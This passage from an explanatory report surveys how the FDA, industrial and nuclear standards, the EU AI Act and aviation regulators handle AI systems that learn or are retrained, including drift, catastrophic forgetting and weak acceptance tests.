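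A plan can also include changes that the software makes automatically or that adapt it to one hospital. The FDA is therefore more open than the aviation regulators to software that learns in operation, but only within limits that the FDA has reviewed beforehand.

How well a plan protects against forgetting depends on its acceptance tests. Suppose that developers retrain a pneumonia detector for a new type of scanner, and the plan requires only that overall sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases found, doesn't fall. The results on 1,000 cases might be:

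| Scanner | Cases | Found before retraining | Found after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old type | 900 | 810 (90%) | 774 (86%) |
| New type | 100 | 40 (40%) | 80 (80%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 854 (85.4%) |

The update passes, although the detector now misses 36 more cases on the scanners that most hospitals in this example still use. A separate limit for each type of scanner would have revealed the loss.

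### Industrial and nuclear plant

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously:

| Level | Failures per hour, for functions in constant use | Failures per demand, for functions that rarely act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
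| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

In the earlier robot-arm example, the network issues one dangerous command in 1,000 hours, which is 100 times too often to meet even the level 1 target. The circuit fails once in 10,000 demands, which meets the level 3 target. Plant engineers can therefore rely on the circuit alone for the safety function.

For software, IEC 61508 mostly prescribes development methods rather than measured failure rates, because even long tests can't confirm the strictest targets. One of its tables marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The entry concerns using AI to correct faults in a running system, though some engineers take it as a ban on neural networks.

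ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report without requirements, gives more specific advice. It classifies AI by its role, such as carrying out a safety function, helping engineers develop one, or, like the network in the robot example, only affecting how often the safety function has to act. It also distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known methods are enough. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to add requirements and worked examples.

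In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends more caution as the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy increase. Its shared principles are not requirements, so each country's existing law still governs whether a plant may use or retrain a network. In the United States, for example, a nuclear power plant's operator must assess a change before making it, and some changes need the regulator's approval first.

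### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must reduce the risk of harmful feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a traffic-light controller that gives one road too little green time may cause drivers to avoid that road, then learn from the lighter traffic that the road needs even less green time.

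Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. This requirement would count against a detector meant for Los Angeles but trained only on data from German streets.

Retraining can require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the law. The law requires one after a "substantial modification", meaning either an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or a change to its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans are similar.

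These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, such as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

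The Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through each sector's rules. EASA is therefore writing its own rules, and an aircraft system may be banned from learning in operation even though the Act contains no such ban.

### Forgetting and shift in the official texts

Regulators often mention distribution shift, usually calling it "drift". In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they would detect data drift after a system enters service. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts mentioned dataset drift in their 2021 principles for medical machine learning.

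Regulators address forgetting only in general terms. EASA warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates, and the FAA warns that learning systems may adapt in ways that reduce their performance and safety. The 2021 medical principles call for controls on degradation when developers retrain a model. None of these passages uses the term "catastrophic forgetting" or states how much of its earlier performance a model may lose in an update.

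A general duty to test each new version covers forgetting in principle, but developers could meet it with a test as weak as the one for the pneumonia detector.

### Too strict or too weak

Some critics think the rules will slow useful development. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports industry concern about the cost of complying with EASA's proposal. A ban on learning in operation can also keep known errors in service. If developers can retrain a runway detector in a week to cope with snow glare, but need six months to assure the new version, aircraft fly with the worse network for those six months.

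The FAA recognises that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update a system, and it wants methods that match the effort to the risk. EASA similarly states that a tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently check its output. The FAA also wants to gain experience with small drones and experimental aircraft before it allows AI in more critical functions.

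The evidence for learning in operation is too thin to justify lifting the ban on it in safety-critical functions. After adapting to Singapore, the driving model still had most of its added error, and such adaptation can cause forgetting. The case for plans like the FDA's is stronger, because they can shorten the wait for an update without letting an untested network take control.

The opposite criticism is that developers can satisfy the rules with weak evidence. EASA warns that current technology may be unable to meet some of its objectives. Researchers have objected that some objectives can be checked only by experiment and that others cannot be checked at all. One EASA objective concerns generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on a network's error on new data, but the classical bounds are far too loose for large networks. Developers also have difficulty showing that training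 data represents the operating domain, because nobody can list everything a camera might see.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people can't understand or track how it makes decisions. Applied strictly, this would exclude most deep networks, since researchers can explain only fragments of what happens inside them.

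Medical approvals show that the concern about weak evidence is justified. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. For 126 devices, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the test. For 93, they didn't report testing at more than one site. The manufacturers may have submitted more evidence to the FDA, but a hospital that relied on the summaries couldn't have told whether a device would work on its own patients.
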